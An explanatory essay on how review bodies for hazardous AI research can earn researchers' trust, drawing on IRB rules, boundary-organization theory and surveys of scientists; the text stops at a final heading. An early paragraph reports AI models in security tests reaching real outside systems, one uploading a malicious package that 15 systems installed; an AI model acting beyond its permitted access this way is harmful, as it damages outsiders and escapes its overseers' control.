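# What makes a review body for hazardous AI research credible to the researchers it serves

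## What is a review body for hazardous AI research, and why does it need researchers' trust?

A review body is a committee or organization that judges whether, and on what conditions, a piece of research should be funded, carried out or published. American hospitals and universities set up such bodies for research on human subjects years before a 1974 law required them, and biology has its own for work with dangerous organisms. Artificial intelligence (AI) has few, though several groups have proposed them. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, encouraged the field to explore an advisory board like the one US biology has.

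A review body can judge research only on the information it has, most of which comes from the people who want to do the research. It therefore needs researchers' trust, meaning their willingness to submit work, describe it candidly and abide by the ruling. A body with this trust is credible to researchers, regardless of how others view it.

### Harm from doing the work and harm from publishing it

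Hazardous AI research is AI research whose conduct or results could cause serious harm to people outside the project, by accident or misuse. Sometimes the work itself causes harm before there is a paper to review. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that its models had entered real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

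In other cases the experiment is harmless but releasing the result is dangerous. In February 2019 the research lab OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model that is weak by present standards, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It released a smaller version first, then larger ones in stages over the rest of the year. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) reported in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that some researchers supported the decision, while many prominent ones openly criticized it. One critic, Zachary Lipton, suggested that holding the model back was either futile or a way to create hype.

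Whittlestone and Ovadya trace such disputes to differences in a few beliefs. People disagree about the risks, because secrecy can also do harm by concentrating power in a few wealthy labs. They also disagree about whether restraint works if another group will release the same thing anyway, and whether much more dangerous systems will arrive soon enough to justify building review procedures early. Developments since 2019 have largely settled the third question. The first two remain open, and a researcher who answers them differently from the reviewers can reject a ruling without being careless or selfish.

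GPT-2 is an example of dual-use research, which is done for a legitimate purpose but has results that could also be used to do harm. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use in language technology more narrowly, as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes unintended side effects, such as gender bias in machine translation. Hazardous AI research is a broader category than either because it also includes accidents like those of 2026.

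The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. Review can create such a hazard. If authors must list the ways someone could misuse their work, the published list may help an attacker. The Partnership on AI suggests still requiring the full list for review but redacting parts of it before publication. A body that works this way has to keep the redacted parts secret, and researchers have to trust it to do so.

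### When a body can step in, and with what powers

Review can happen at the funding stage, before or during the experiment, or at publication. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, tied Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review to the release of grant money so that it would reach projects before researchers had settled their data, models and methods of evaluation. But early reviewers have less information. Whittlestone and Ovadya, who argue for early review, concede that much AI research develops general capabilities with countless possible uses, and Kaffee and colleagues note that potential harms often become clearer once the code or model exists.

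Reviewers at the publication stage can see the risks more clearly than earlier reviewers, but they have fewer options. A conference or journal can ask for cuts, delay a release, or limit the code to people it has vetted, but it cannot undo an accident that happened in the lab. To prevent harm from how the research is conducted, oversight matters most during the experiment itself. A single approval at the start may not be enough, because the plan can change or the equipment can turn out to be misconfigured.

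Review bodies differ in their powers as much as in their timing. The weakest can only give advice. The US biology board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, once recommended redacting parts of some research, then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript. As the Partnership on AI observes, this meant nobody found out whether the original recommendation would have been followed. Stronger bodies can attach conditions to their approval, and even stronger ones can veto a project.

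A standard setter writes rules that it expects others to follow, but it need not decide on individual projects. For example, the Partnership on AI has suggested a set of risk levels for AI research, modelled on the biosafety levels for life science laboratories. One organization can hold several of these powers, or several organizations can share them, as when a central office writes the rules and local committees apply them.

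### What institutional review boards cover

The US system for research on human subjects separates writing the rules from deciding on individual projects. An institutional review board, or IRB, is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. A national commission that Congress created in 1974 studied these boards, and its report appeared as the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978). The commission held that investigators should not be the only judges of their own studies, because their pursuit of knowledge can conflict with their subjects' welfare. It wanted the department to write the rules and check that boards were properly constituted, and the boards alone to decide on projects. The boards would be able to approve a study, require changes or disapprove it, and to suspend approval later if unexpected serious harm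 occurred.

An IRB checks each study against a fixed list of requirements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, as they stood in July 2026, the board must find, among other things, that the study minimizes risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, that the selection of subjects is equitable, and that investigators will obtain informed consent. Under the same criteria, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule's example is an effect on public policy.

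This wording comes almost unchanged from the commission's 1978 comments. The commission also said that such consequences could matter to an institution deciding whether to host the research, and that an IRB could advise the institution's leaders in such cases. The current approval criteria omit this.

The commission did not explain the exclusion. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on human research, gives a reason. SACHRP's test is causal proximity, or how directly a harm follows from the research. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. The study could stigmatize the families, and an IRB should weigh that harm because it would follow directly from the study or its results. The findings might also lead some government to put such families under surveillance.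 SACHRP considers that harm speculative and dependent on a chain of other events, so it falls outside the IRB's job.

By this standard, the misuse of a published AI model is a remote harm, because it depends on what someone else later decides to do with the model. The 2026 incidents affected outsiders directly, and SACHRP wants IRBs to consider direct harm to people who are not subjects. But SACHRP's advice concerns studies that have human subjects, and a test in which a model attacks a practice target has none, so it would probably never reach an IRB.

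That first requirement may well keep more AI research out of review than the long-range exclusion does, so deleting the exclusion would change less than one might expect. Many university boards, including Stanford's, do not count a study of an algorithm as human subjects research, so Bernstein and colleagues conclude that most AI research falls outside IRB review. The Partnership on AI adds that US requirements may not apply to privately funded work at all, and that exemptions for second-hand data and quality assurance could cover much of the rest.

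A review body for hazardous AI research would have to consider what other people might do with the findings, a question IRBs must leave alone. Reviewers can check a consent form against a rule, but they can rarely prove a forecast of misuse. A researcher who loses a year's work because of such a forecast therefore has more reason to think the decision arbitrary.

### Why legal powers are not enough

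Even if a legislature gave an AI review body a full veto, the body would still need researchers to tell it what they were doing. Researchers know the limits and likely applications of their work better than anyone, and the Partnership on AI points out that applying any policy precisely depends on how faithfully they report. The 2026 incidents, for example, came to light because Anthropic searched its own test transcripts.

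Researchers fail to report some risks because they have never considered them. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology, Kaffee and colleagues found that 77% thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. The survey had 48 complete responses, nearly all from Europe and North America. People who finish a questionnaire on dual use are probably more concerned about it than their colleagues, so the true level of attention is probably lower.

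Other omissions may be deliberate. The Partnership on AI says researchers may fear that if they draw attention to a risk, a funder will back out, a conference will reject the paper, the public will turn hostile, or a rival will publish first while the paper is in review. It warns conferences against judging a paper only by the dangers its authors describe, because authors would learn to describe fewer. It admits that its own proposal to ask for more discussion of consequences from papers that make larger contributions gives authors a similar reason to play down their contributions.

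Researchers can also avoid a body altogether:

- They can relabel the work. The line between research and product development is blurred in AI, and a company can describe a study as quality assurance.
- They can move it. Many academics also hold positions at technology companies, and no single standard of review applies across countries.
- They can publish first. A preprint, blog post or code release needs no referee, and a veto is worth little once the files are public.

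The Partnership on AI does not report how many people use these openings, but they take little effort to use, and a review body would have trouble detecting most of them.

IRBs are a useful check on this argument because they have legal force. The commission's 1978 report to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed sanctions up to the loss of federal research money, but the commission evidently did not think sanctions would be enough. It expected boards to follow approved studies largely through investigators' own reports. Boards could send observers, but the commission thought this would strain their limited resources and might intrude on confidential relationships. It also wanted members whose experience and competence would ensure that investigators respected the board's decisions, and it wanted boards to explain any refusal and let the investigator respond.

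Legal power is still useful. Control over grant money brings in researchers who would never have volunteered for review, and the threat of losing that money deters open defiance. But such power does much less to make researchers report a worrying result that only they have seen.

### Trust, and whether a body deserves it

Researchers' trust in a review body differs from public trust, which is the confidence of people outside the field that the body protects them. A panel that approved everything within a week might please researchers but alarm the public. The commission wanted IRBs to have the respect of both investigators and the surrounding community, and it did not assume that earning one group's respect would earn the other's.

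A review body is trustworthy if it judges risks competently, deals fairly with the people before it and protects what they tell it. Researchers can trust a body that does none of this well. They may even trust it because of capture, where reviewers drift into serving the people they should be checking. The Partnership on AI worries about a related failure, in which reviewers and researchers believe they have dealt with every risk but have missed a serious one. That could leave everyone worse off than if they had stayed alert. A competent body can also lose researchers' trust by moving too slowly for the field or never explaining its decisions.

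Four qualities might earn researchers' trust. Independence is freedom from pressure by funders, employers, governments and others with a stake in the decision. Expertise is the ability to understand the work and judge its dangers accurately. Representation means that the people affected by a decision, including researchers, have a voice in making it. A track record is a history of decisions that lets researchers predict how the body will treat them.

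The commission asked for versions of the first three. It wanted each IRB to have at least one member from outside the institution, enough scientists to analyze the risks, and a diverse membership, which it expected to "enhance the IRB's credibility". That expectation was a judgment, not a finding from a comparison of boards. The commission also saw that expertise and independence can conflict, because the people who understand a field best usually have interests in it. It therefore wanted scientists to fill at least a third of the seats but no more than two-thirds.

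## What does the theory of boundary organizations say a review body needs?

An IRB that has to satisfy both investigators and the community around them is close to what scholars of science policy call a boundary organization, which works between two communities, such as scientists and government, and answers to both. Their theory comes largely from environmental and agricultural policy, where such organizations mostly supply information that others act on. A review body has a harder job, because it can tell a researcher to stop. But both depend on people who could ignore them, and the theory gives specific reasons why people do or don't.

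### From boundary work to boundary organizations

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn wrote about "boundary work", the ways people separate science from non-science. The policy scholar David Guston explains in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001) that researchers first used the idea to study how scientists protect their authority from threats such as fraud and pseudoscience. The idea rests on the claim that no fixed set of methods separates science from everything else. People draw the line in particular disputes, and they often stand to gain from where they draw it.

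In *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987), Sheila Jasanoff examined disputes over the regulation of substances that cause cancer. Scientists, officials and interest groups argued over whether a question belonged to science or to policy, because the label determined who had the authority to answer it. A review body for hazardous AI research would face the same kind of dispute. Whether a published method would help an attacker is largely a technical question, but how much risk the public should bear for the sake of the knowledge is a value judgment. Reviewers who present their whole ruling as a technical finding are claiming authority over a judgment that others may think they should make themselves.

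Keeping scientific and policy questions strictly apart may not help. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, cites a later study by Jasanoff of scientists who advised US regulators. Policy making became harder when participants insisted on a clean separation and easier when they deliberately blurred the boundary. But Jasanoff's cases did not show how much blurring was too much, and Guston wanted to know what could keep the boundary stable while people worked across it.

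*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) had already supplied part of the answer in its study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. The museum's first director, Joseph Grinnell, worked on how species form and spread, and his research depended on people with quite different aims, including amateur collectors, hired field hands, university administrators and a wealthy patron. He gave them precise rules for collecting and describing specimens, so that their work would be usable whatever their reasons for doing it.

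These groups also shared what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognize as the same thing. A boundary object can be a repository, such as the museum's collection; an "ideal type", such as the general description of a species; an area with an agreed outline, such as the state of California; or a standardized form. Star and Griesemer conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". They add that the leaders of such a project must respect the other groups' interests or lose their help, unless they use coercion. Grinnell was in much the same position as a review body.

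Guston saw a gap in this account. Boundary objects keep relations stable only while everyone consents to use them, and researchers had not explained what happens when someone stops. Guston's proposal was that an organization could hold the arrangement together more firmly. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, give such an organization three defining features:

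- It gives people on both sides the opportunity, and sometimes an incentive, to create and use boundary objects.
- It involves people from both sides, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
- It stands between politics and science, with a distinct line of accountability to each.

### Answering to two principals

Guston explains the double line of accountability with principal-agent theory, which comes from economics. In this theory, a principal cannot do a task directly and delegates it to an agent, who usually knows more about the work and may want different things. The principal therefore has difficulty telling, before delegating, which candidates are suitable (adverse selection) and, afterwards, whether the agent is doing what it promised (moral hazard). Principals typically respond with incentives and monitoring.

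In science policy, the government is normally the principal and researchers are its agents. Officials have long known they are at a disadvantage. In 1884, the geologist John Wesley Powell told a congressional commission that the law could not directly control scientific work, because the people doing it constantly had to modify it. With hazardous AI research, adverse selection is the problem of knowing which laboratories to trust with dangerous experiments, and moral hazard is the problem of knowing whether a laboratory has kept to the plan reviewers approved.

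A boundary organization is an agent of both politicians and scientists. Each group supplies resources the organization needs and judges whether it has served that group well. In Guston's account, the organization is stable because it is accountable to these opposing authorities, not because it is insulated from them.

Guston's main example is the Office of Technology Transfer at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (Guston 1999) describes how politicians wanted NIH's own laboratories to produce useful innovations but could not easily tell how hard the scientists were trying, so they offered the scientists incentives for innovation that could be measured. Giving inventors a share of the royalties from their licensed inventions is one such incentive.

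Patents suited both sides, since they could establish which scientist had made a discovery first and were a sign to politicians that the research was productive and might lead to a commercial drug. The technology transfer office handled the negotiations between scientists and politicians as part of its routine work. Guston credits the office with stabilizing their relationship by acting successfully as an agent for both.

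Technology transfer is a favorable case for the theory because it can give each principal more of what it wants. A review body will sometimes refuse researchers' requests, so it must offer them something to make up for that. It might protect them from blame if they follow its advice, or find a way to release most of a result that they would otherwise have to withhold entirely. If review only takes up researchers' time and limits what they can publish, double accountability will probably not be enough to keep researchers using it.

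The theory also suggests that a review body can be independent while answering to others. Guston argues that a body gains room to act when it answers to two sides that want different things. His example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions. Democrats and Republicans both sat on its governing board and used its reports, so it had good reason to stay neutral, and it earned a reputation for doing so. Answering to both parties did not protect its funding, however, and Congress abolished it in 1995, mainly to show that it was cutting spending.

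A formal line of accountability, such as a right to nominate some members or appeal a ruling, would let researchers object to a review body without abandoning it.

### Scientific credibility, salience and legitimacy

Guston's theory concerns how an organization survives between two communities. A related body of work asks when people on one side will act on information from the other. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue that people will do so only if they see the information as scientifically credible, salient and legitimate. Information is credible to them if they find the technical evidence and arguments adequate, salient if they find it relevant to the decision they face, and legitimate if they find the process that produced it fair, unbiased and respectful of differing interests and values.

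The argument starts with a simple case, in which one scientist advises one official. If the two never talk, the scientist will probably answer a question the official does not have, so the advice lacks salience. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official has to decide whom to believe, and scientific credibility begins to matter. If more officials with conflicting interests are then involved, each will want to know who chose the question and whose concerns the scientists considered, which are matters of legitimacy.

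Cash and colleagues argue that information will have little effect if any one of the three attributes falls below a threshold with an audience that matters, even if the other two are high. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, did not address the questions that mattered to the governments it was meant for, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the organizers gave priority to peer review and careful vetting of participants, but delegates from developing countries began to question a process that included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

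The attributes can support one another. Letting a broader range of people help set the questions may make the answers more relevant and the process seem fairer, and local knowledge may improve the science. But involving decision makers can also make the findings look politically biased, while excluding them to protect the science can leave researchers working on the wrong problem. Cash and colleagues say they have not found a formula for striking the balance.

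The same group's follow-up, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they raise all three attributes at once. This line of research identifies communication, translation and mediation as functions that help. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* also treats all three attributes as conditions for producing useful science.

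Communication has to be two-way and ongoing. Staff at a center that forecasts El Niño's effects on Pacific islands met regularly with water managers, farmers and emergency officials to learn what information those groups needed. Translation makes jargon and unfamiliar ways of presenting evidence, such as probabilistic forecasts, easier to understand. Mediation deals with conflicts of interest, often by deciding what each side controls. A mediator might let farmers choose the questions for a study but leave the methods and peer review to the scientists. In AI review, a mediator might similarly let researchers propose ways to make a project safer but not decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

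### How the cases were compared

Cash and colleagues combined a review of earlier research, workshops with practitioners, and original case studies in four areas: water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop research, and North Atlantic fisheries. In describing their method, they give no criteria for choosing these four. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, the 2003 paper drew on more than 30 case studies.

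The most useful comparisons are between places that faced a similar problem with different arrangements. On the Great Plains, farmers were pumping water from a shared aquifer faster than rain replenished it. Guston and colleagues report that David Cash's research there included interviews with more than 80 scientists, managers, farmers and others, a survey of 220 county agricultural agents, and data from nine counties in three states.

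In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state officials chose the questions for a computer model of the aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal scientists did the modelling and had their work peer reviewed, while technicians from the local water district measured the wells. The district's manager and the county agricultural agent mediated between them. The agent had two principals of the kind Guston describes. A state university employed the agent, but an elected county committee oversaw the agent's work and could recommend that the university fire the agent.

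Several water districts in Texas also wanted to limit pumping by the late 1990s, but they had no close links to university or federal scientists. Without a model that people believed, local managers could not convince their constituents that limits were worthwhile or work out which limits were best. They then began to build relationships like Nebraska's. The contrast supports the theory, although Nebraska also had a long head start, having developed its process since the 1970s.

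Crop breeding gives the clearest example of a trade-off. The International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center in Mexico is part of a worldwide network of agricultural research centers. Scientists in conventional breeding programs kept farmers out because they worried that farmers' participation would make it impossible to standardize field trials and so damage the work's scientific credibility.

Excluding farmers protected the experiments, and the research stayed scientifically credible, but it lost salience. The new varieties were less useful because they did not suit local growing conditions or the way farmers already worked, and they lacked qualities farmers wanted, such as good taste and a long storage life. The process also lost legitimacy because nobody had consulted the farmers who were supposed to plant the crops.

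The center later tried several ways of breeding crops together with farmers. Cash and colleagues describe this as an attempt to find a balance and say its effects still need study. So they have better evidence that excluding farmers caused a problem than that including them solved it.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, may have faced a similar trade-off. In the late 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry distrusted each other's research. Each agreed to pay about $3 million, half the institute's budget. The sponsors approved the members of its board, which then acted independently. A separate committee published a critique alongside each finished study. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, chaired the founding board, which included the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs.

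In 1993 a National Academy of Sciences review found that the institute's research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. The reviewers advised it to work more closely with its sponsors and worry less about balanced funding. Their advice suggests that some of the distance that made the institute believable had also made it less useful, although the review, as Guston and colleagues summarize it, did not test that explanation. A review body could have the same problem if its careful, neutral decisions came after the researchers had already published or moved on.

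### How well does the theory hold up?

One problem is that the attributes overlap. Before cod stocks collapsed off eastern Canada, official estimates used catch data from large offshore boats but had no equivalent way to include the falling catches of inshore fishermen. Inshore fishermen objected that the estimates were wrong. Their complaint was clearly about both scientific credibility and legitimacy, though Cash and colleagues classify it as mainly about legitimacy because the process considered only one group's observations. People who cannot check evidence themselves often judge it by who took part and how the process worked, and they judge legitimacy on the same grounds.

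The estimates clearly needed the inshore data, even if some complaints fit more than one attribute. But the overlap between attributes makes it hard to show that any one of them caused a success or failure, and a review body would need to know which one did before deciding whether to spend its money on better experts or fairer hearings.

Measurement is a more serious difficulty. Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist but don't say where, and they allow the thresholds to vary between issues and over time. A supporter of the theory can therefore explain any failure by saying that some attribute must have been too low.

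Researchers can also infer the attributes from the success they are supposed to explain. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes a long-running program that provides satellite data through regional centers. It credits the program's legitimacy to respected local hosts, its scientific credibility to leading scientists and its salience to user involvement. These explanations are plausible, but they could be given for almost any program that lasted. *A framework for transdisciplinary boundary work* uses the attributes as a stand-in for impact, because impact is hard to measure. That may be practical for running a project, but it assumes that the attributes lead to impact, so it cannot show that they do.

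Supporters can reply that the attributes are perceptions, so researchers can ask people about them before the outcome is known. Studies of procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision is made, already measure something close to legitimacy separately from whether people got what they wanted. Supporters can also point to comparisons that include failures, like the one between Nebraska and Texas. Both replies are fair, but the first describes a test that could be done, and the second rests on a few cases that differ in many other ways. Guston and colleagues called their workshop a "plausibility probe", not a formal test.

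In *Toward a general theory of boundary work*, some of the theory's own developers acknowledge that most of its evidence came from single local or national cases, largely in relatively simple situations in Europe and North America (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010). They therefore studied a research partnership on tropical forests that had worked at ten sites around the world since 1994. They found six kinds of boundary work, more than earlier studies had documented, and concluded that each needs its own strategy.

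According to Clark and colleagues, what an organization needs depends partly on how people will use its knowledge. When researchers are adding to general understanding, the main challenge is scientific credibility. Advising one farmer or minister is a different task, as is supporting negotiations among people with conflicting interests. A review body does some of each. A private warning to one laboratory resembles advice to a single decision maker, but a rule for the whole field has to be negotiated. The study by Clark and colleagues extends the theory beyond rich countries, but it does not fix the problem of studying successes, because they chose a program that had already won an award for its work.

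John Parker and Beatrice Crona raised a different objection in 2012, after studying a boundary organization at an American university. In Guston's model, an organization has two principals and can satisfy the interests of both. Parker and Crona argued that a real organization may face many stakeholders whose demands cannot be reconciled, so it has to keep managing the tensions between them and never reaches a stable settlement.

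Guston can accept much of this. He claimed only that the two sides would negotiate inside the organization while its relations with the outside world stayed stable, not that they would agree. *International Boundary Organisations and the Knowledge-Governance Interface*, a study of United Nations biodiversity talks about genetic sequence data, also found that mediation did not depend on reaching consensus. Groups could work together partly because they could interpret a central term, "digital sequence information", differently.

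This reply works less well for a review body. Negotiators can leave a term vague for years, but a published paper either contains the dangerous method or it doesn't. Delays and restricted access leave some room for compromise, but when researchers insist on full publication and officials insist on secrecy, one side will lose. Parker and Crona seem to be right on this point, and a review body should be judged partly by whether the losing side keeps working with it.

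### What the theory predicts

Applied to a review body, the three attributes become questions that a researcher might ask about a ruling.

| Attribute | What a researcher would ask | How a review body could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific credibility | Is this judgment of the risk technically sound? | It bases a refusal on an attack that specialists know would not work |
| Salience | Does this help me decide what to do, and did it come in time? | It warns of "possible misuse" without saying what to change, or replies after a rival has published |
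| Legitimacy | Did they treat me fairly and consider what I stand to lose? | It gives no reasons and no chance to respond |

The theory predicts that strength in one row will not make up for serious weakness in another, so expertise should be necessary but not sufficient. Representation should help with legitimacy and often with salience, but at some point more seats for outsiders could make researchers doubt the panel's technical judgment. A body might ease this conflict by consulting widely when it writes its criteria and leaving individual cases to a smaller expert group. The US National Assessment of Climate Change did something similar, starting with regional stakeholder groups and later turning to more selective expert analysis.

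A body that answers only to the government, or only to the industry, should have trouble with the other side. The committee that assessed Canada's Atlantic fish stocks was closely tied to the government's fisheries department, and inshore fishermen believed that both were politicized. The department later opened the process to more people, and preliminary interviews suggested that the reforms had improved the legitimacy and scientific credibility of its estimates.

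In the theory, a track record matters because people who cannot judge evidence directly often trust an organization that has been right before. AI researchers can judge much of the technical evidence themselves, so they may rely on reputation less than the public does. They would need the body's reputation most when a ruling depends on secret information about threats, which they cannot check.

The theory is less useful for explaining candor. It mainly explains whether people will use the information they receive, but a review body also needs researchers to hand over information that could count against them. The Nebraska case cannot show whether farmers would have reported heavy pumping that might have led to a cap, because the water district's own technicians measured the wells.

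A proper test would measure researchers' views of a body before it ruled on their work, and track separately whether they submitted risky projects, described them fully and followed the rulings. It would have to take place where researchers could realistically avoid review, because obeying to keep a grant is weak evidence of trust. The theory would fail for this kind of organization if researchers who rated the body highly on all three attributes were no more candid than those who rated it poorly. It would also be in doubt if researchers trusted any body that approved their papers and distrusted any that refused them, regardless of how it decided. If a body that answered only to a government or a company kept receiving candid reports from researchers who were free to avoid review, a second principal would not be necessary.

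## What do researchers say they want from a review body?

If the theory of boundary organizations is right, researchers should care both how a review body treats them and whether it understands their work. IRBs offer a way to check this, because scientists have dealt with them for decades and several teams have asked those scientists what a good board would be like.

The first large survey of this kind was *What Scientists Want from Their Research Ethics Committee* (2006), by Patricia Keith-Spiegel, Gerald Koocher and Barbara Tabachnick. In it, 886 American biomedical and social scientists rated the importance of 45 ways an institutional review board (IRB) might behave. Keith-Spiegel summarized the results in *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006). Qualities related to fair treatment ranked highest, and protecting research participants ranked seventh.

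Labude, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff*, later compared their results with the American ones. The five descriptions the Americans rated highest included a board that reviews proposals promptly, one whose members keep personal biases out of their judgments, and one that upholds participants' rights while helping research go ahead. The five they rated lowest included a board that suggests edits to documents, one with a diverse membership, and one with more than one lay person.

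The ranking, which puts protecting participants seventh, is good evidence of what researchers want for themselves but weak evidence that they would give up participants' safety to get it. In the questionnaire that came out of this work, researchers rate how important each quality is "to do your best work". Scientists could believe that protecting people is the whole point of an IRB and still answer that a quick decision does more for their own work. One of the top five items also mentions participants' rights.

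### What counts as fair treatment

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher drew on organizational justice theory, which comes from the study of workplaces. According to this theory, employees continually judge whether their organization treats them fairly, and these judgments affect how they behave. Researchers depend on an IRB's decisions much as employees depend on their organization's, even though they don't work for the IRB.

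Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of outcomes, including burdens, compared with what others in a similar position get. Koocher gives an example in *How IRBs can improve investigators' opinion* (2006). Koocher had a federal grant to offer therapy to 120 families who had lost a child, and the IRB wanted the consent form to warn parents that the researchers would have to report any child abuse. Koocher thought the warning could harm grieving families, and asked whether the board required it for every other study involving families. If the board had singled out this study, the burden would have been unfair even if the review had followed the rules.

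Procedural justice concerns how the decision is made. *Breaking the silence* (2026), a study of mistreatment at work, lists the psychologist Gerald Leventhal's tests for a fair procedure. Decision makers should apply it consistently and without bias, use accurate information, correct their mistakes, hear the people concerned and act ethically. Koocher's IRB corrected its mistake by dropping the warning.

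In another of Koocher's cases, from *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), accurate information settled a review board's concerns. Koocher wanted to ask seriously ill adolescents whether they ever worried about dying. A physician on the board objected that nobody could ask children such a thing, and other members began to have doubts. Koocher's team then pointed out that researchers elsewhere had already asked hundreds of young people the same question with no reported ill effects, and the board approved the study. Reviewers who forecast the misuse of an AI model will seldom have a similar record of past results to consult.

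Interactional justice is how decision makers treat people personally. One IRB would not even tell Koocher who its members were until Koocher mentioned a possible freedom of information request. Keith-Spiegel thinks respect matters most in keeping angry researchers from trying to get around a board.

Informational justice, which some theorists count as part of interactional justice, means giving people an adequate explanation. A colleague told Keith-Spiegel about an IRB that announced rejections in a form letter with an X in a box marked "Disapproved". Keith-Spiegel recommends written reasons, partly because board members may notice a bias when they try to justify it on paper.

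### How fairness compares with expertise and independence

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher turned the 45 descriptions into a questionnaire, the IRB Researcher Assessment Tool (IRB-RAT). Respondents rate each description twice on a seven-point scale, once for its importance in an ideal board and once for how well it fits the board they know. The difference between the two ratings shows where a board disappoints them. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015) found several tools for assessing ethics boards but little validation of them. The IRB-RAT was the only one researchers had used in a replication study.

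Labude and colleagues put the questions to biomedical researchers and their support staff in Singapore, and 71 people finished. This is a small sample, and the response rate is unknown because institutions forwarded the invitations. But the average ratings of an ideal board put the 45 items in much the same order as the American ratings had, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical orders). These are some of the Singapore averages:

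| Description of the board | Importance in an ideal board | Fit with the respondent's own board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews proposals promptly | 6.63 | 3.80 |
| Upholds participants' rights while helping research go ahead | 6.59 | 4.53 |
| Works with researchers to settle disagreements | 6.58 | 4.26 |
| Keeps members' personal biases out of reviews | 6.54 | 5.13 |
| Doesn't suppress sound, lawful research for fear of outside criticism | 6.50 | 5.07 |
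| Fully explains refusals and required changes | 6.43 | 4.84 |
| Sees protecting participants as its main function | 6.39 | 5.79 |
| Has at least one member who knows the field | 6.18 | 4.70 |
| Makes members with a conflict of interest step aside | 6.18 | 5.72 |
| Has a diverse membership | 5.74 | 4.74 |
| Has more than one lay member | 4.51 | 4.83 |

Expertise in the researcher's own field ranks in the lower half of the 45 items, well below speed, though its average rating of 6.18 out of 7 is still very high. Researchers may also need less specialist knowledge from an IRB, which can check a consent form without being able to reproduce the experiment. A body that has to decide whether a published method would help an attacker needs much more technical skill, and researchers would probably notice sooner if it were missing.

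On independence, respondents cared a good deal about having a board that stands up to outside critics, and somewhat less about members stepping aside when they have a conflict of interest. But 37 of the 73 people who rated the item on conflicts did not know whether their own board's members did this, while nearly everyone could say whether their board was prompt. Researchers see how long a review takes and how politely the board writes to them, but they rarely see the deliberations, so a body could be scrupulously independent and get little credit unless it found a way to show researchers that it was.

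Researchers rated having more than one lay member the least important item of all, so representation came last if it means seats for people outside research. That item was also the only one on which respondents' own boards scored above the ideal, though the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers did want a say themselves. They rated being invited to present their position when a concern arises at 6.39, and having a board that listens to appeals at 6.13. None of the 45 items covers whether a board's past decisions were consistent or turned out to be right, so these surveys don't measure how much researchers value track record.

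Researchers rank their priorities differently in different places. Labude and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier study at a hospital in India and found a much weaker rank correlation, 0.48. Only the absence of personal bias made the top five in both, and it had also been in the American top five. Lay members and editorial suggestions were near the bottom in all three countries.

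Results from China suggest that even the broad ranking of fairness over expertise may not be reliable. For *Cross-cultural validation of the IRB Researcher Assessment Tool* (2021), Liu, Wu and colleagues translated the questionnaire and collected 470 valid responses from researchers and IRB staff in Hunan province. *Performance of IRBs in China* (2022), which apparently uses the same responses, groups the items into eight themes. For an ideal board, researchers gave procedural justice an average rating of 6.23 and competence 6.22, and all eight themes averaged between 6.13 and 6.26.

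One reason may be that people who rated one quality highly tended to rate all of them highly. Liu and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different items move together, of 0.989 for the ideal ratings, where the maximum is normally 1. They interpret this in the usual way, as a sign of reliability, but it also means that the questionnaire did little to separate respondents' views on fairness from their views on competence. The same overlap makes scientific credibility and legitimacy hard to tell apart in Cash and colleagues' theory.

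The Chinese researchers were also much happier with their boards than researchers in Singapore were. They rated their boards 5.80 on average, against 6.21 for the ideal, while in Singapore the gap on promptness alone was almost three points. The boards in Hunan may be better. However, Liu and colleagues recruited through a chat group of IRB members, staff and researchers, who passed the link on to colleagues, and people who are friendly with a board may rate it generously. Koocher has told institutions not to use the tool to compare themselves with one another. It was meant for a board to survey its own researchers, change what bothered them, and survey them again a year later.

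### What researchers may do when review seems unfair

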